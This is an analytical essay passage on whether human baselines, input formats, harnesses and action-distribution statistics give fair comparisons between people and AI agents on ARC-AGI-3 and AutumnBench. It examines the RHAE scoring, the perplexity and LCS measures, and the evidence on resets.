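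The weights are better justified. Early levels serve as tutorials, and an agent can sometimes get through them by chance, so passing them is weak evidence that it understood the game. Scoring levels separately also makes sense, because levels differ greatly in length. In the game vc33, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 fewer than five. If the metric used total actions, a few wasted actions on level 6 would outweigh anything that happened on level 1.

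The five finishers illustrate the complaint about noise, because with so few people, one absence can nearly double an agent's score on a level. If the person who took 18 actions had missed the session, the remaining counts would be 22, 30, 41 and 90. The upper median would then be 41, and the agent's score would rise from 44% to 83%. If the person who took 90 had been absent instead, the baseline would have stayed at 30 and the score at 44%.

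Averaging over many levels removes much of this noise, since some baselines will be too strict and others too lenient. The public games alone have 183 levels. A score for the whole benchmark is therefore much more reliable than a score for one game. A claim that an agent "beats humans" at a particular level may depend on which people were tested that day.

The Foundation chose the cap to keep exploits from dominating, but the cap also limits superhuman scores, so RHAE can't distinguish between agents that have passed the baseline. An agent built by Zeng and colleagues completed all the public levels with 57% of the baseline's total actions and scored 99.2%. A version that used half as many actions could have gained less than one point. Reporting total actions beside the score would solve this without changing the metric.

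### What an average player would score

With help from an AI model, the forum critic used the Foundation's charts to estimate that the average tester would score between 40% and 80%. The public data allow a more precise estimate.

The average tester's RHAE on the 25 public games can't be above about 64%. A player's score on a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels they completed, however efficiently they played, and ARC Prize lists how many levels the ten most successful players of each game completed. If the remaining players completed as many levels as the listed results and solve counts allow, the maximum possible score is 64%, averaged over the players of each game and then over the games. If they completed no levels, it is 59%.

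The real average must be lower, because many players took more actions than the baseline. The five finishers in the worked example average 79% on their level. If finishers on real levels are similarly spread out, the average tester would score around 50%. This estimate is rough, but it falls within the critic's range and rules out the top of it.

Even a typical person who finishes every level would usually score below 100%, because the baseline combines the middle result from each level and a real person is rarely in the middle on all of them. For example, a player might take half the baseline number of actions on half of the levels and twice the baseline number on the rest. With equal weights, that player would score 115% on each fast level and 25% on each slow one, for an average of 70%.

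These estimates describe testers in a 90-minute session who could earn more by abandoning a hard game. People with more time and a reason to persist would complete more levels, though not necessarily in fewer actions. The testers' average score therefore underestimates what an average person could do.

Whether 100% is a fair standard depends on what "human-level" means. The Foundation defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under that definition, it makes sense to ask whether an agent can learn every game that some people can learn, as fast as those people did. It makes much less sense to describe an agent that scores 60% as worse than the average person, because the average tester probably scored below 60% on the public games.

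The Foundation could settle the question by scoring its own testers with the formula and publishing the mean. It has already done part of this for the game re86, in a chart that shows each human player's progress from level to level and RHAE score.

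## Are the person and the agent playing the same game?

Comparing a person's action count with an agent's is fair only if both faced the same task, and having the same rules isn't enough to ensure that. In AutumnBench and ARC-AGI-3, people and models receive the game in different forms and have different kinds of memory. Some things also require time or actions from a person but neither from a model.

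### Moving pictures and lists of colours

In AutumnBench, a person watches coloured cells move on a grid, while a model gets each grid as text, in an array that names every cell's colour. Most worlds measure 16 by 16, so a typical observation is 256 words long. A person can see at once that a block is falling, but the model has to compare two arrays and find that a word has moved 16 places further along.

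The person's display keeps running while they think, which adds no-ops. The model's game waits for its answer, so the model gets a no-op only by choosing one. No-op counts therefore measure different things for the person and the model, which can distort any statistic that includes them. The model also has an advantage from playing untimed, because it can think for minutes between two frames of a fast-moving world, while a person has at most a third of a second.

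People learn what the test will involve from an interactive tutorial, while models read a description. Warrier and colleagues' published prompts instruct the model to explore "efficiently and effectively", which it could take as a reason to stop early. All the prompts list reset as an action, but only the change detection prompt states that the model can reset at any time. People have a reset button on the screen.

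It isn't clear how much of the history the models could see. According to the paper's main text, they received the full history at every step, but their prompts state that they can see only the most recent states and should keep notes on a scratchpad. A model without its early observations might repeat experiments or miss a pattern that develops slowly, which would look like poor exploration.

Warrier and colleagues did test whether the wording of the instructions matters. They gave three models four versions of the prompt on problems from eight worlds, using all three types of test. One version included worked examples from the tutorial that people used. The scores are averages on a scale from 0 to 1:

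| Model | Original prompt | More explicit instructions | Refined by an AI tool, with sample play | With the human tutorial's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| o3 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Of the 18 differences in score between two prompts for the same model, 15 are below 0.1. The other three involve Claude's score with the original prompt. The largest, 0.20, is about five problems out of 24, so it could partly be noise. The prompt with tutorial examples is closest to the instructions people got. Compared with the original prompt, it raised o3's score slightly, left Gemini's unchanged and lowered Claude's.

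The human aggregate player scored 90.2% on the whole benchmark, so rewording the prompt is unlikely to explain much of the gap. But because the test varied only the instructions, it doesn't measure how much the models lost by reading lists of colours instead of watching a moving picture. That is probably a bigger difference than the instructions.

### "Identical information" in ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize states that in ARC-AGI-3, "Humans and AI received identical information." It bases this claim on giving both the same prompt and list of actions, and on telling neither that this was an ARC Prize test.

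The claim is close to true for the instructions. The official prompt in *ARC-AGI-3* begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest tells the model how to reply and that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn, which would make no sense to a person playing at a keyboard. The instructions give neither the person nor the model a hint about any particular game.

The games are also turn-based, so they avoid the timing problem in AutumnBench. The Foundation chose this design to test reasoning rather than reflexes. No action is recorded while a person stops to think. But people had a time limit, whereas models have a limit on actions. A person in a hurry may find it easier to press a key than to work out what it will do.

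The claim is weaker for what the players see. People see a picture, but according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), models in the official tests received only a text version of each frame, which means 4,096 colour codes for a 64-by-64 grid. Anyone could redraw the picture from this text, but the text is probably harder to interpret, just as few people could recognise a friend from a list of the pixel values in a photograph.

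Language models read lists far better than people do, so only an experiment can show how much the text format lowers their scores. Han and colleagues ran one with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the official setup, replacing the text with pictures raised the model's score on the public games from 13% to 47%. In their own agent, VISTA, which stores all past frames for the model to look at again, the model scored about the same with text as with pictures.

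Memory may explain why the format mattered so much in one setup and so little in the other. A text grid takes up about 4,000 tokens, the units in which a model processes its input, while a picture takes about 308. The official setup dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, which is enough for at most 42 text grids. The human reference is about 685 actions per game. Text grids may therefore have hurt the model mainly by pushing earlier turns out of the record. It's also possible that VISTA's extra tools made up for poor perception. In either case, "identical information" describes the comparison poorly, because a person remembers most of a game and the model could see at most its last 42 screens.

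Some developers give their agents both formats. ARC Prize describes a prize-winning agent called The Duck, which gets a picture, the text grid and a tool for zooming in, and chooses among them as needed. Its developers credit its gains to this mixture and to better underlying models.

People can also enter moves more easily, by pressing a key or clicking on an object. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, a model replies with a label such as ACTION1, and for a click it must give two coordinates between 0 and 63. A model can choose an object and still give coordinates that miss it. The software lets a model retry a reply in the wrong format, but not a click in the wrong place.

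### Five ARC-AGI-3 games as text

Another way to make the comparison fairer is to show people characters instead of a picture. Battleday and colleagues rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games in the style of DiG-bench, where people and models both read the game's state from a short string of characters. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that had scored 0.4% on private ARC-AGI-3 games in March 2026, cleared every level of all five.

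People's advantage in steps did not reappear either. Gemini averaged 29 steps per level and people averaged 47, but the medians were 24 and 23, so a few long levels probably account for most of the difference between the averages.

This is good evidence that the rules that survived the translation into text were not too hard for Gemini to discover. Something else must have contributed to its poor results on ARC-AGI-3. Battleday and colleagues suggest visual perception, among other things, but their experiment can't isolate its effect. Some of the original puzzles depend on space in a way that a line of text can't reproduce, so the new versions were not exact copies. The rewriting may have removed the hardest part of a game along with the picture. It also made every observation short, so the model could keep far more of the game in memory.

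The equal step counts are even harder to interpret. Text takes away a format that people are good at, so their advantage could have disappeared because they got slower. The comparison also uses only the best human play and the best Gemini run for each game, so it doesn't show how typical players and runs compare. Some of those Gemini runs came from a setup with extra tools.

Battleday and colleagues ran a cleaner test on the 70 games of DiG-bench. They gave Gemini a short description of each game's rules and goal, but no advice on strategy, and its wins rose from 18 games to 69. Since Gemini won nearly every game once it knew the rules, the interface had not caused its earlier losses. Repeating this test on the original ARC-AGI-3 games would show how much of a model's difficulty comes from finding the rules and how much from reading the screen or carrying out a plan.

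### What counts as an action

*ARC-AGI-3* counts an action whenever the player submits a move that affects the state of the game. It doesn't count a model's reasoning, tool use or internal retries, or a person's thinking. The same rule applies to both, but an agent with the right tools can do far more between moves than a person can.

Suppose a player has worked out the rules of a sliding-block level but not the moves that solve it. A person can think a few moves ahead but then has to try moves on the board, and every attempt uses up actions. An agent that can run code can write its own copy of the level, search thousands of move sequences there, and play only the one that works.

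ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a setup that let it run code. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and patrols, and another to check its predictions against the real game. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

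Rehearsing off the board can't replace exploration, however, because the copy contains only the rules the agent has already discovered or guessed. If stepping on a red cell opens a gap somewhere else, the agent has to find that out in the real game. Rehearsal mostly saves actions spent on execution, along with some badly chosen experiments. A low action count may therefore mean that the agent explored well, or that it explored no better than a person and then planned perfectly.

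The uncounted thinking costs money, but RHAE doesn't include that cost or the cost of human testers. Astra's highest-scoring run in the standard setup, which gave it no code to run, cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 per game. ARC Prize puts the cost of its human testers at about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses.

### The dispute over harnesses

A harness is software that gives a model memory, tools or a procedure for choosing actions. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the Foundation decided that official scores would come from models without one. Some software always has to pass the screen to the model and return its move, but the Foundation kept this to a minimum.

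The Foundation's main worry was that a harness can contain its makers' understanding of the games. To prove this was possible, it released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions. A subtler harness might contain only strategy advice or a well-chosen set of tools, but the model would still get credit for work people had done. The Foundation also pointed out that its human testers solved games without training, strategies or external tools, and it expects a truly general system to manage without special help too.

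The Foundation also had some experimental evidence. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. On a variant of TR87, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University that let it search and process its history with Python. On BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness. The Foundation concluded that the text format isn't what limits models, because the model could play TR87 through it. It also concluded that success with a harness doesn't carry over to unseen games.

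These two games don't fully support either conclusion. The Duke harness let the model process the text with code, so it may have succeeded by working around the format. TR87 also wasn't one of the three games the researchers started from, so the 97.1% score is evidence that the harness carried over to at least one other game. BP35 is a harsh test, since few people solved it either. The results do show that the same harness can make an enormous difference in one game and none in another, so a high score on a few games is a poor guide to how well a harness works in general.

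The opposing view is that a harness can simply give a model what people already have. OpenAI found that the official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long histories instead of losing the oldest part, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much text. No human tester played under the original conditions, since a person who decides to test a red cell still remembers why after pressing the key.

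The Foundation reasonably replies that the prompt tells the model its answer will carry over, so the model can write its plans there. Deciding what to write down is a useful skill to test. But people didn't have to do it, so a setup that depends on it is a worse comparison with people than one that preserves the model's reasoning.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of OpenAI's case. In a response quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" between companies with different settings, but considered it acceptable if they report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results for two setups. Its Standard harness lets a model keep whatever notes it writes, and its Provider Adapter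 harness uses the memory features designed by the model's maker. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

Fairness between companies is a separate matter from fairness between people and models. For the second, each part of a harness needs its own comparison with what people had. Han and colleagues make this possible because they added to the official setup one step at a time, again with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games:

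| Added at each step | Score | Did the human testers have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (official setup with text) | 13% | |
| Pictures instead of text | 47% | Yes |
| More actions and time | 52% | Partly: they had no action limit, but little time |
| One continuous conversation, summarised when too long | 66% | Yes, in their own memory |
| Two files of notes, with advice to build and revise a model of the game | 70% | No |
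| Every past frame, with a tool for inspecting any part | 94% | Partly: they could look again at the current screen |
| Exact colour values of chosen pixels | 99% | No |

The steps that mostly restore what people have raise the score from 13% to 66%. The remaining 33 points come from additions that at least partly exceed what people have, such as perfect recall of every earlier screen. This division is rough, because the gain from each step depends on the steps before it. A stronger model might need less help, and the public games may have been in the training data, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. Still, both sides of the dispute have a point, since the original official setup took away memory that people had, and the near-perfect score relied on aids that they didn't have.

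In DiG-bench, Battleday and colleagues help people with memory by encouraging them to take notes and showing the full history of their moves below the game, so that both people and agents can look up what happened earlier. With the same help, the ARC-AGI-3 testers would probably have needed fewer actions, which would have made the human baseline harder to beat.

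## Why can a comparison of action distributions mislead?

An action distribution gives each action, or type of action, as a share of all the actions a player takes. If someone presses the right arrow six times in ten moves, its share is 60%. Shares seem to make it easy to compare people with agents, because they appear to remove the effect of how long each one played.

Warrier and colleagues used three statistics of this kind to describe how players explore the worlds of AutumnBench: the share of each type of action, how predictable a player's actions were, and how many different cells each player clicked. They concluded from the first two that people explore more purposefully than AI models, which neglect resets and no-ops as ways of testing ideas. That conclusion may well be right, but all three statistics are weaker evidence than they appear.

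### Shares of resets and no-ops

According to Warrier and colleagues, resets and no-ops each make up 12.5% of people's actions during exploration. Together, they make up less than 7% of every model's actions and only 2.1% of Claude 4 Sonnet's.

Warrier and colleagues calculated the 12.5% figure for people's resets by counting unique actions. Ten clicks on one cell add one action to the total, while clicks on two different cells add two. Each arrow key also counts once. A reset has no position or direction, so it seems to count once however often the player presses it, and the same goes for a no-op. Most readers will misread the figure as meaning that people reset once in every eight actions. PPC Land's *MIT researchers expose major gaps in AI world understanding* gives people's resets as "a rate of 12.5 percent", and Warrier and colleagues also write in their discussion that people use resets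 in 12.5% of their actions.

Suppose a player clicks five different cells, uses one arrow key, resets, and at some point does nothing (a no-op). Counting each unique action once gives eight actions, so resets and no-ops each have a 12.5% share. The reset share would be the same whether the player reset once in 200 moves or forty times.

The equal figures for resets and no-ops also support this reading. Because people's display produced no-ops automatically, a count of every action would contain far more no-ops than resets. If each type of action can count only once, the two shares will be equal for anyone who used both.

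The fit isn't perfect, though. In the published table of unique actions, people average about 16 different clicks and three arrow keys per world. Adding one reset and one no-op makes 21 unique actions, so each would have a share of about 5%. Averaging the shares from individual runs would give a higher figure, because each action's share can be 20% or more in a run with hardly any clicks. The table doesn't list runs separately, so it can't show whether that average would reach 12.5%. Warrier and colleagues have released a dataset, which could be used to recount the resets if it includes every action.

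The models' low shares are still informative. Claude averaged about 11 different clicks and arrow keys per run, so a single reset or no-op would have given it a share of about 8%. Its average of 2.1% suggests that it tried either action in only about a quarter of its runs. This supports the claim that Claude often overlooked these actions, but it doesn't show how often people used them.

There have also been errors in the figures in the paper, which Warrier and colleagues first posted in October 2025 and have since revised. An early version put all models below 7% for resets and no-ops combined, but reported 11.5% for o3. It also reported that clicks and arrow keys made up 98.6% of Claude's actions, which leaves 1.4% for everything else, but gave the remainder as 2.1%. The discussion compares people's share for resets alone with the models' share for resets and no-ops combined. Counting both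 actions for both groups gives 25% for people and less than 7% for the models, so the mistake makes the gap look smaller than it is.

Even a correct share of no-ops can't show whether a player waited at a useful moment. In a world labelled 6JVMF, a blue cell drifts around by itself. Claude pressed the arrow keys, noted where the cell went each time and concluded that the left key moves it right while the other three move it left. Its notes record no no-ops before the test began. It saw the cell move without any input only once the test had begun. One no-op at the start would have shown that the cell moves by itself. A person playing the same world doesn't have to think of waiting, because the cell starts to drift before they touch a key. People can therefore learn some of what they would learn from no-ops just by watching the display.

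### Normalised perplexity

The second statistic measures how evenly a player spreads their actions. Warrier and colleagues take a short stretch of play, called a window, and slide it along the trajectory. Let *p(a)* be the share of the window's actions that fall on action *a*, and *K* the number of different actions in the window. Then

> H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)
>
> P = 2^H
>
> normalised perplexity = (P − 1) / (K − 1)

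*H* is the entropy of the distribution, a standard measure of unpredictability. The perplexity, *P*, is easier to interpret because it is an effective number of actions. It is 4 for a player who uses four actions equally often and close to 1 for a player who nearly always uses the same one. The last step puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

Warrier and colleagues treat a high value as a sign of random behaviour and a low value as a sign of targeted behaviour. People had lower values than the models, both at the end of exploration and on average throughout it. The researchers took this to suggest that people are better at learning how a world works.

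No-ops alone can produce a low value. At three steps a second, someone who presses one key a second leaves about seven no-ops in every ten steps. If the three key presses are all different, the action shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 1.36 and a perplexity of 2.56. With four different actions in the window, the normalised value is 1.56/3, or 0.52, which makes the behaviour look fairly focused. If the no-ops are left out, three equally common actions remain and the value is 2/2, or 1.0, which makes the same behaviour look completely random.

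It isn't clear which method Warrier and colleagues used. In their definition, they mention arrow keys and click positions but not no-ops or resets. When they compared how people play before and after a reset, they kept the no-ops and described them as deliberate waiting. If they also kept no-ops when comparing people with models, part of the difference comes from the display.

Leaving out the no-ops would not fix everything, because the formula also handles variety badly. These are its values for some other ten-action windows:

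| Actions in the window | Different actions | Perplexity | Normalised perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different clicks | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Left and right in strict alternation | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Eight lefts, two rights | 2 | 1.65 | 0.65 |
| Six lefts, four different clicks | 5 | 3.41 | 0.60 |
| Nine lefts, one right | 2 | 1.38 | 0.38 |

A player who alternates between two keys gets the same maximum value as one who never repeats an action, although the first is perfectly predictable. The player with six lefts and four different clicks gets a lower value than the one with eight lefts and two rights, despite trying more actions. This happens because *K* is the number of different actions the player used in that window, so dividing by *K* − 1 removes most of the information about variety, which plain perplexity would keep. Neither version depends on order, so shuffling the ten actions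 changes nothing.

Even a measure without these faults wouldn't distinguish learning from repetition. In 6JVMF, Claude got its blue cell to the left edge and kept pressing keys there while the cell went back and forth between two positions. Warrier and colleagues cite this as repetitive behaviour that yields no new information. A player stuck like this can get a low value if most of the presses are on the same key. Repetition can also be good exploration, because chance plays a part in 19 of the 43 worlds and a player has to try an action more than once to find out whether it always has the same effect. A player who sees something surprising late on may start trying many new actions, which raises the value just as they are learning the most.

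About 20 people attempted each problem, so researchers could check whether those with lower perplexity did better on the later test of what they had learned. If they did, the measure would be useful despite its faults. An overall difference between people and models can't show this, because the two groups differ in many other ways.

### The average over a whole run

Warrier and colleagues summarise a whole trajectory by plotting normalised perplexity against the player's progress through exploration, from 0 at the first step to 1 at the last, and calculating the area under the curve. This area equals the curve's average height. They interpret a small area as a quick change from random to focused play, and consider the measure fair across environments and agents.

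But the area also depends on when the player stops. Suppose two players both have a value of 1.0 for their first 20 actions and 0.3 from then on. One stops after 40 actions and the other after 400. The area is 0.65 for the first player, whose actions were random for half of the run, and about 0.34 for the second, whose actions were random for a twentieth of it. The second player therefore appears to have learned much faster, even though both became focused after 20 actions.

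People's and models' runs differ in length by about a factor of ten, according to Warrier and colleagues, and people's runs are almost certainly the longer ones. Claude's complete history, including the test, averaged 13,271 tokens. A 16 by 16 grid needs at least 256 tokens if each cell takes one, so the history could hold at most about 52 grids of that size. A person's display goes through 52 steps in less than 18 seconds. So longer runs could give people a smaller area even if they needed as many actions as a model to settle down.

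A better measure of speed would be the number of actions a player takes before the value falls below some fixed level and stays there. This measure would still have the other problems of normalised perplexity, but players would no longer appear to learn faster just because they stopped later.

### How many different cells players click

The third statistic seems simpler. The current version of the AutumnBench paper states that people clicked more different positions than every model in every environment. The table behind this claim shows otherwise. In at least 12 of the 43 worlds, one of the models has a higher average than people:

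| World | People | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B58F3 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 6JKKA | 2.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| XHGKQ | 1.0 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 11.3 |
| YS322 | 75.7 | 13.7 | 23.3 | 9.7 |

People have the highest average in most worlds, sometimes by a wide margin, as in YS322. But in the same table, people used about three of the four arrow keys on average, while Claude used about 3.7. Someone who looked only at arrow keys would conclude that Claude explored more thoroughly.

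People's averages are also odd because all 86 in the table, for clicks and arrow keys in 43 worlds, end in .0, .3 or .7, as multiples of a third do. This would be expected for the models, because each model played each of a world's three problems once. But people made about 60 attempts per world, so their averages should end in any digit, and only about three in ten would end in .0, .3 or .7 by chance.

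Judging from the numbers, Warrier and colleagues most likely used one human run per problem, though they might instead have taken some whole-number summary of the 20 attempts. Using one run would fit their use of an aggregate player, since they could have picked a run with about the 80th-percentile score. If they did, the table describes 129 selected runs out of roughly 2,580, probably by better players than most. One person who clicked nearly everywhere could also greatly affect a world's average.

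### Which total to divide by

Run length distorts almost any measure of behaviour, and dividing by it can replace one distortion with another. Suppose a person's run lasts 600 steps, including three resets and 480 no-ops that the display added. A model's run lasts 40 steps, all of them chosen, including one reset. The person has more resets in total, but dividing by run length makes the model's reset rate five times the person's. If the added no-ops are excluded, both reset once every 40 steps.

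| Measure | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Resets per run | 3 | 1 |
| Resets per step | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Resets per chosen action | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The person resets three times as often, a fifth as often or equally often, depending on the measure. For comparing habits, the rate per chosen action is usually the best of the three, because time spent thinking doesn't affect it. But it also leaves out deliberate waiting, so researchers would have to report long pauses separately.

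Counting only unique actions doesn't solve the problem either, because each action's share then depends on the length of the run. Warrier and colleagues used a random player to measure how hard their problems are. At each step, it is equally likely to choose a click, any of the four arrow keys or a no-op, and it picks a random cell for each click. On a 16-by-16 grid, it would click about 10 different cells in 60 steps and about 83 in 600. The no-op would make up about 7% of its unique actions in the short run and 1% in the long one, although the player chooses it on about one step in six in both.

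Long runs can lower the share of resets and no-ops by adding new clicks. But they also give a player more chances to reset at least once, which raises the share. Without the full logs, it's hard to know which effect was stronger for people.

Another remedy is to compare matched prefixes, the first part of each run cut to the same length. For example, researchers could take everyone's first 30 chosen actions and count how many runs included a reset in that span. The cut has to be measured in chosen actions rather than steps, because a person's first 30 steps take at most ten seconds. Researchers also need to be careful with runs that end before the cut, because dropping them would remove the players who stopped exploring soonest, who may be the most confident or the least interested.

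Matched prefixes cover only the beginning of a run. If people mostly reset late, after they have formed an idea worth testing, a comparison of the first 30 actions would miss those resets. Repeating the comparison at 30, 100 and 300 actions would help, if enough models play that long.

### Averages that describe nobody

Suppose half of the people who play a world never reset and the other half reset ten times each. The average is five resets, though no one reset five times. A model that never resets would look unlike people when compared with that average, even though half of them never reset either.

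Pooling is even riskier for counts of different actions. If ten people each click five different cells and no two people click the same cell, the pooled record has 50 different clicks. A single model run with five different clicks would be as varied as each person's, but would seem ten times narrower than the pooled record. To avoid this, researchers can calculate the statistic for each person first and then show the distribution. A reader could then see, for example, that a model's figure is lower than those of 18 of the 20 people who attempted the same problem, which is much more informative than a gap between two averages.

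Statistical tests should treat the person as the unit as well. The roughly 2,580 human attempts in AutumnBench come from 517 people, and someone who resets often will probably do so in all five of their problems. A test that treats every attempt or every reset as independent will make the evidence look stronger than it is.

Warrier and colleagues ran each model only once on each problem, citing the cost. Language models' replies are usually partly random, so a second run could go quite differently. Much of this variation averages out across all 129 problems, so a statement such as "Claude rarely resets" is fairly safe. Figures for individual worlds are much less reliable because they are based on only three runs. If a model has a one-in-four chance of resetting during a run, there is a 42% chance that it won't reset in any of its three runs in a world. Comparing models with people world by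 world would require several runs of each problem.

### What the player could have done

A comparison of action distributions can mislead when people and models have different actions available. In AutumnBench, the models' general instructions list two actions that people's controls don't include during exploration. One quits the environment, and the other steps through a recorded sequence in one type of test. In 6JVMF, Claude tried this "step" action while exploring, and it had no effect. A count of Claude's actions would include this attempt, which no person could have made. Researchers can compare only the actions available to both people and models and report the rest separately.

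The number of cells people can click also varies from world to world. The grid in 4N7BB is three by three, and people clicked an average of 9.0 different cells, which means they clicked all nine. The largest grid has 625 cells. When an average covers worlds with such different limits, a few large worlds can dominate it.

Random play is a useful reference because it shows what a player would do in the same world without learning anything. In JXQAW, people clicked an average of 18.7 different cells on a five-by-five grid. A player clicking at random would reach the same number after about 34 clicks. The table doesn't give the total number of clicks people made, so we can't tell from it whether they explored systematically.

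For resets, there is no obvious random rate. Warrier and colleagues' random player never resets, so any player who resets even once will exceed it. If reset were a seventh equally likely option, the random player would return to the start about every seven steps and see little of the world. It would be more useful to compare each player's run with the same actions in shuffled order. The shuffled run has the same number of resets, so any remaining difference must come from when the player chose to reset.

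Random play can also reveal problems with the scores used to judge exploration. In AutumnBench's planning problems, the player has to bring part of the grid into a given state. The random player did this within 1,000 steps with an average probability of 40%, and in nine worlds it always succeeded. The five models in the main comparison scored between 14% and 35%. They probably took far fewer steps, so their lower scores don't mean that they understood less than a random player. But in the nine worlds where random play always succeeded, reaching the goal is poor evidence that a human or model learned the rules by exploring.

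## How do people and agents use resets?

After a reset, a player can repeat an opening, change one move and see what difference it makes. In most AutumnBench worlds, people reset more than the models did, and Warrier and colleagues conjecture that people use resets to test hypotheses. They may well be right, but most of their evidence also fits other explanations.

### A reset as an experiment

In the invented five-by-five game, the blue cell starts in the bottom left corner and the red cell is two places to its right. A new player presses the right arrow twice, and a gap opens in the grey row. Perhaps the red cell opened it. But perhaps the second press of the right arrow did, or perhaps the gap always opens on the second move of the level. Two resets are enough to choose between these explanations:

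| Attempt | Moves | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | right, right | It opens on the second move |
| 2, after a reset | right, up | It stays shut |
| 3, after another reset | right, up, right, down | It opens on the fourth move |

The second attempt differs from the first by one move, and the gap stays shut, so reaching the second move isn't enough to open it. In the third attempt, the player presses the right arrow a second time while the blue cell is above the red one, and nothing happens. The gap opens only when the blue cell moves down onto the red cell.

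The player couldn't have tested the idea about the second move without a reset, because each attempt has only one second move. A reset also restores things that the screen doesn't show, such as the countdown that closes the gap. If chance played a part, the player would have to repeat each opening several times, since the gap might have stayed shut by luck.

People also reset for reasons other than experimenting, such as being stuck or wanting a tidy screen before trying something unrelated. Counting resets doesn't separate these cases from experiments, so the useful evidence is in the moves that follow. Someone running an experiment repeats their earlier moves up to a chosen point and then does something different.

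In *Strategies to Intervene on Causal Systems Are Adaptively Selected*, Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis (2015) studied how people choose tests of this kind. Participants acted on parts of a simple system to work out which parts affect which others. The most informative tests distinguish between rival explanations. People can also act where their favourite explanation predicts an effect, which may confirm it without ruling out the others. A mixture of the two strategies best described participants' choices. They chose informative tests more often after learning that confirmation worked badly, and less often under time pressure.

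In *Intuitive Experimentation in the Physical World* (Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2018), people interacted with moving objects on a screen to find out the objects' masses or the forces between them. They produced evidence suited to the property they were asked about, and they judged that property more accurately than people who only watched.

Warrier and colleagues cite both studies as examples of deliberate hypothesis testing. The studies show that people experiment, but neither is about repeating an opening after a reset. The result on time pressure is another reason for some caution, because AutumnBench's display keeps moving while people think. Some players may repeat an opening just to see the same thing happen again, which is a weaker test than changing a move.

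### How often people and models reset in AutumnBench

Warrier and colleagues report that people reset at least once in all 43 worlds and reset more than the average model in 33 of them. The five models, which included Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, often went through a world without resetting.

| Model | Worlds in which it never reset | Estimated share of runs with a reset |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 31 | 10% |
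| Qwen3 | 8 | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 55% |
| o3 | 3 | 59% |

The last column is an estimate based on three runs per world. If a model resets in a share *p* of its runs, the chance that it never resets in a given world is (1 − *p*)³. Claude never reset in 31 of 43 worlds (72%), which gives a *p* of about 10%. The estimate assumes that a model is equally likely to reset in every world. If it isn't, the true shares are higher.

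Claude neglected resets, but the other four models used them in about half of their runs, so models in general do not overlook them. Warrier and colleagues illustrate the models' narrow view of which actions are useful with a single set of notes, which comes from Claude, the most extreme case.

The finding that people used resets in every world is hard to interpret without knowing how many human runs it covers. People made about 60 attempts in each world. If only one attempt in ten included a reset, there would still be a 93% chance of finding at least one in every world. But the published table of clicks seems to use only three human runs per world. If the reset figures do too, about three-quarters of runs would need to include a reset to give a 50% chance of finding one in every world. The finding would then be much better evidence that resetting is a normal part of how people explore.

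The comparison with the average model also has problems. Claude almost never reset, which lowers that average, and people's much longer runs gave them more chances to reset. The 12.5% share of unique actions is weak evidence of how often anyone reset.

These results also describe models from 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, scored 39.9% on AutumnBench, compared with 27.5% for o3, the best of the original five. Warrier and colleagues don't report how often Opus 4.6 reset, so it isn't clear whether it also used more resets.

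### Do people repeat their moves after a reset?

Warrier and colleagues also compared what players did just before and just after each reset. They measured how similar the actions were in two windows of equal length, one on either side of the reset.

Their measure uses the longest common subsequence, or LCS. A subsequence is what remains of a sequence after deleting some items and keeping the rest in order. The LCS is the longest subsequence that both windows contain, and the ratio is

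> LCS ratio = length of the LCS / number of actions in a window

Suppose a player presses right, right, up, left, up before a reset and right, up, up, right, up after it. The longest sequence both contain in order is three actions, such as right, up, up, so the ratio is 3/5, or 0.6. An exact repeat scores 1, and two windows with no actions in common score 0.

People averaged 0.637, while the models' averages ranged from 0.188 for o3 to 0.360 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Warrier and colleagues take this as a sign that people rerun nearly the same opening to isolate the effect of one change. The gap is far too large to be sampling error, but several things other than experimentation could produce it.

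The biggest problem is that the researchers kept no-ops in the windows, including those that the display adds automatically for people. If two ten-action windows each contain seven no-ops, the ratio is at least 0.7, whatever the other three actions in each are. A player could press left three times before the reset, click three different cells after it, and still score higher than the human average.

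A lower share of no-ops would also be enough. If no-ops make up 64% of both windows and nothing else matches, the ratio is 0.64. People produce this share when they press about one key a second in the slowest worlds and about three in the fastest, both ordinary speeds for a simple game. No-ops are probably more common near a reset, because the player has to move the pointer to an on-screen button and then look at the restored grid.

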